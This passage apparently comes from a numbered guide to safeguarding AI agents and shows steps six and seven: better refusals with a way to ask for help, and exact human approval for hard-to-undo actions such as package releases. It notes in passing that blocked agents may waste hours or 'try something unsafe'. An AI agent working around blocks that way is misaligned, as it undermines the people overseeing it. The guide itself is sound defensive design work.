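6. **Improve refusals and add a way to ask for help.** The previous two steps will block some legitimate requests, and agents may otherwise waste hours on them or try something unsafe.
7. **Require exact approval for the few actions that are hard to undo.** This comes last because it takes the most attention from people and often needs support from the outside service. Package releases are a good place to start.
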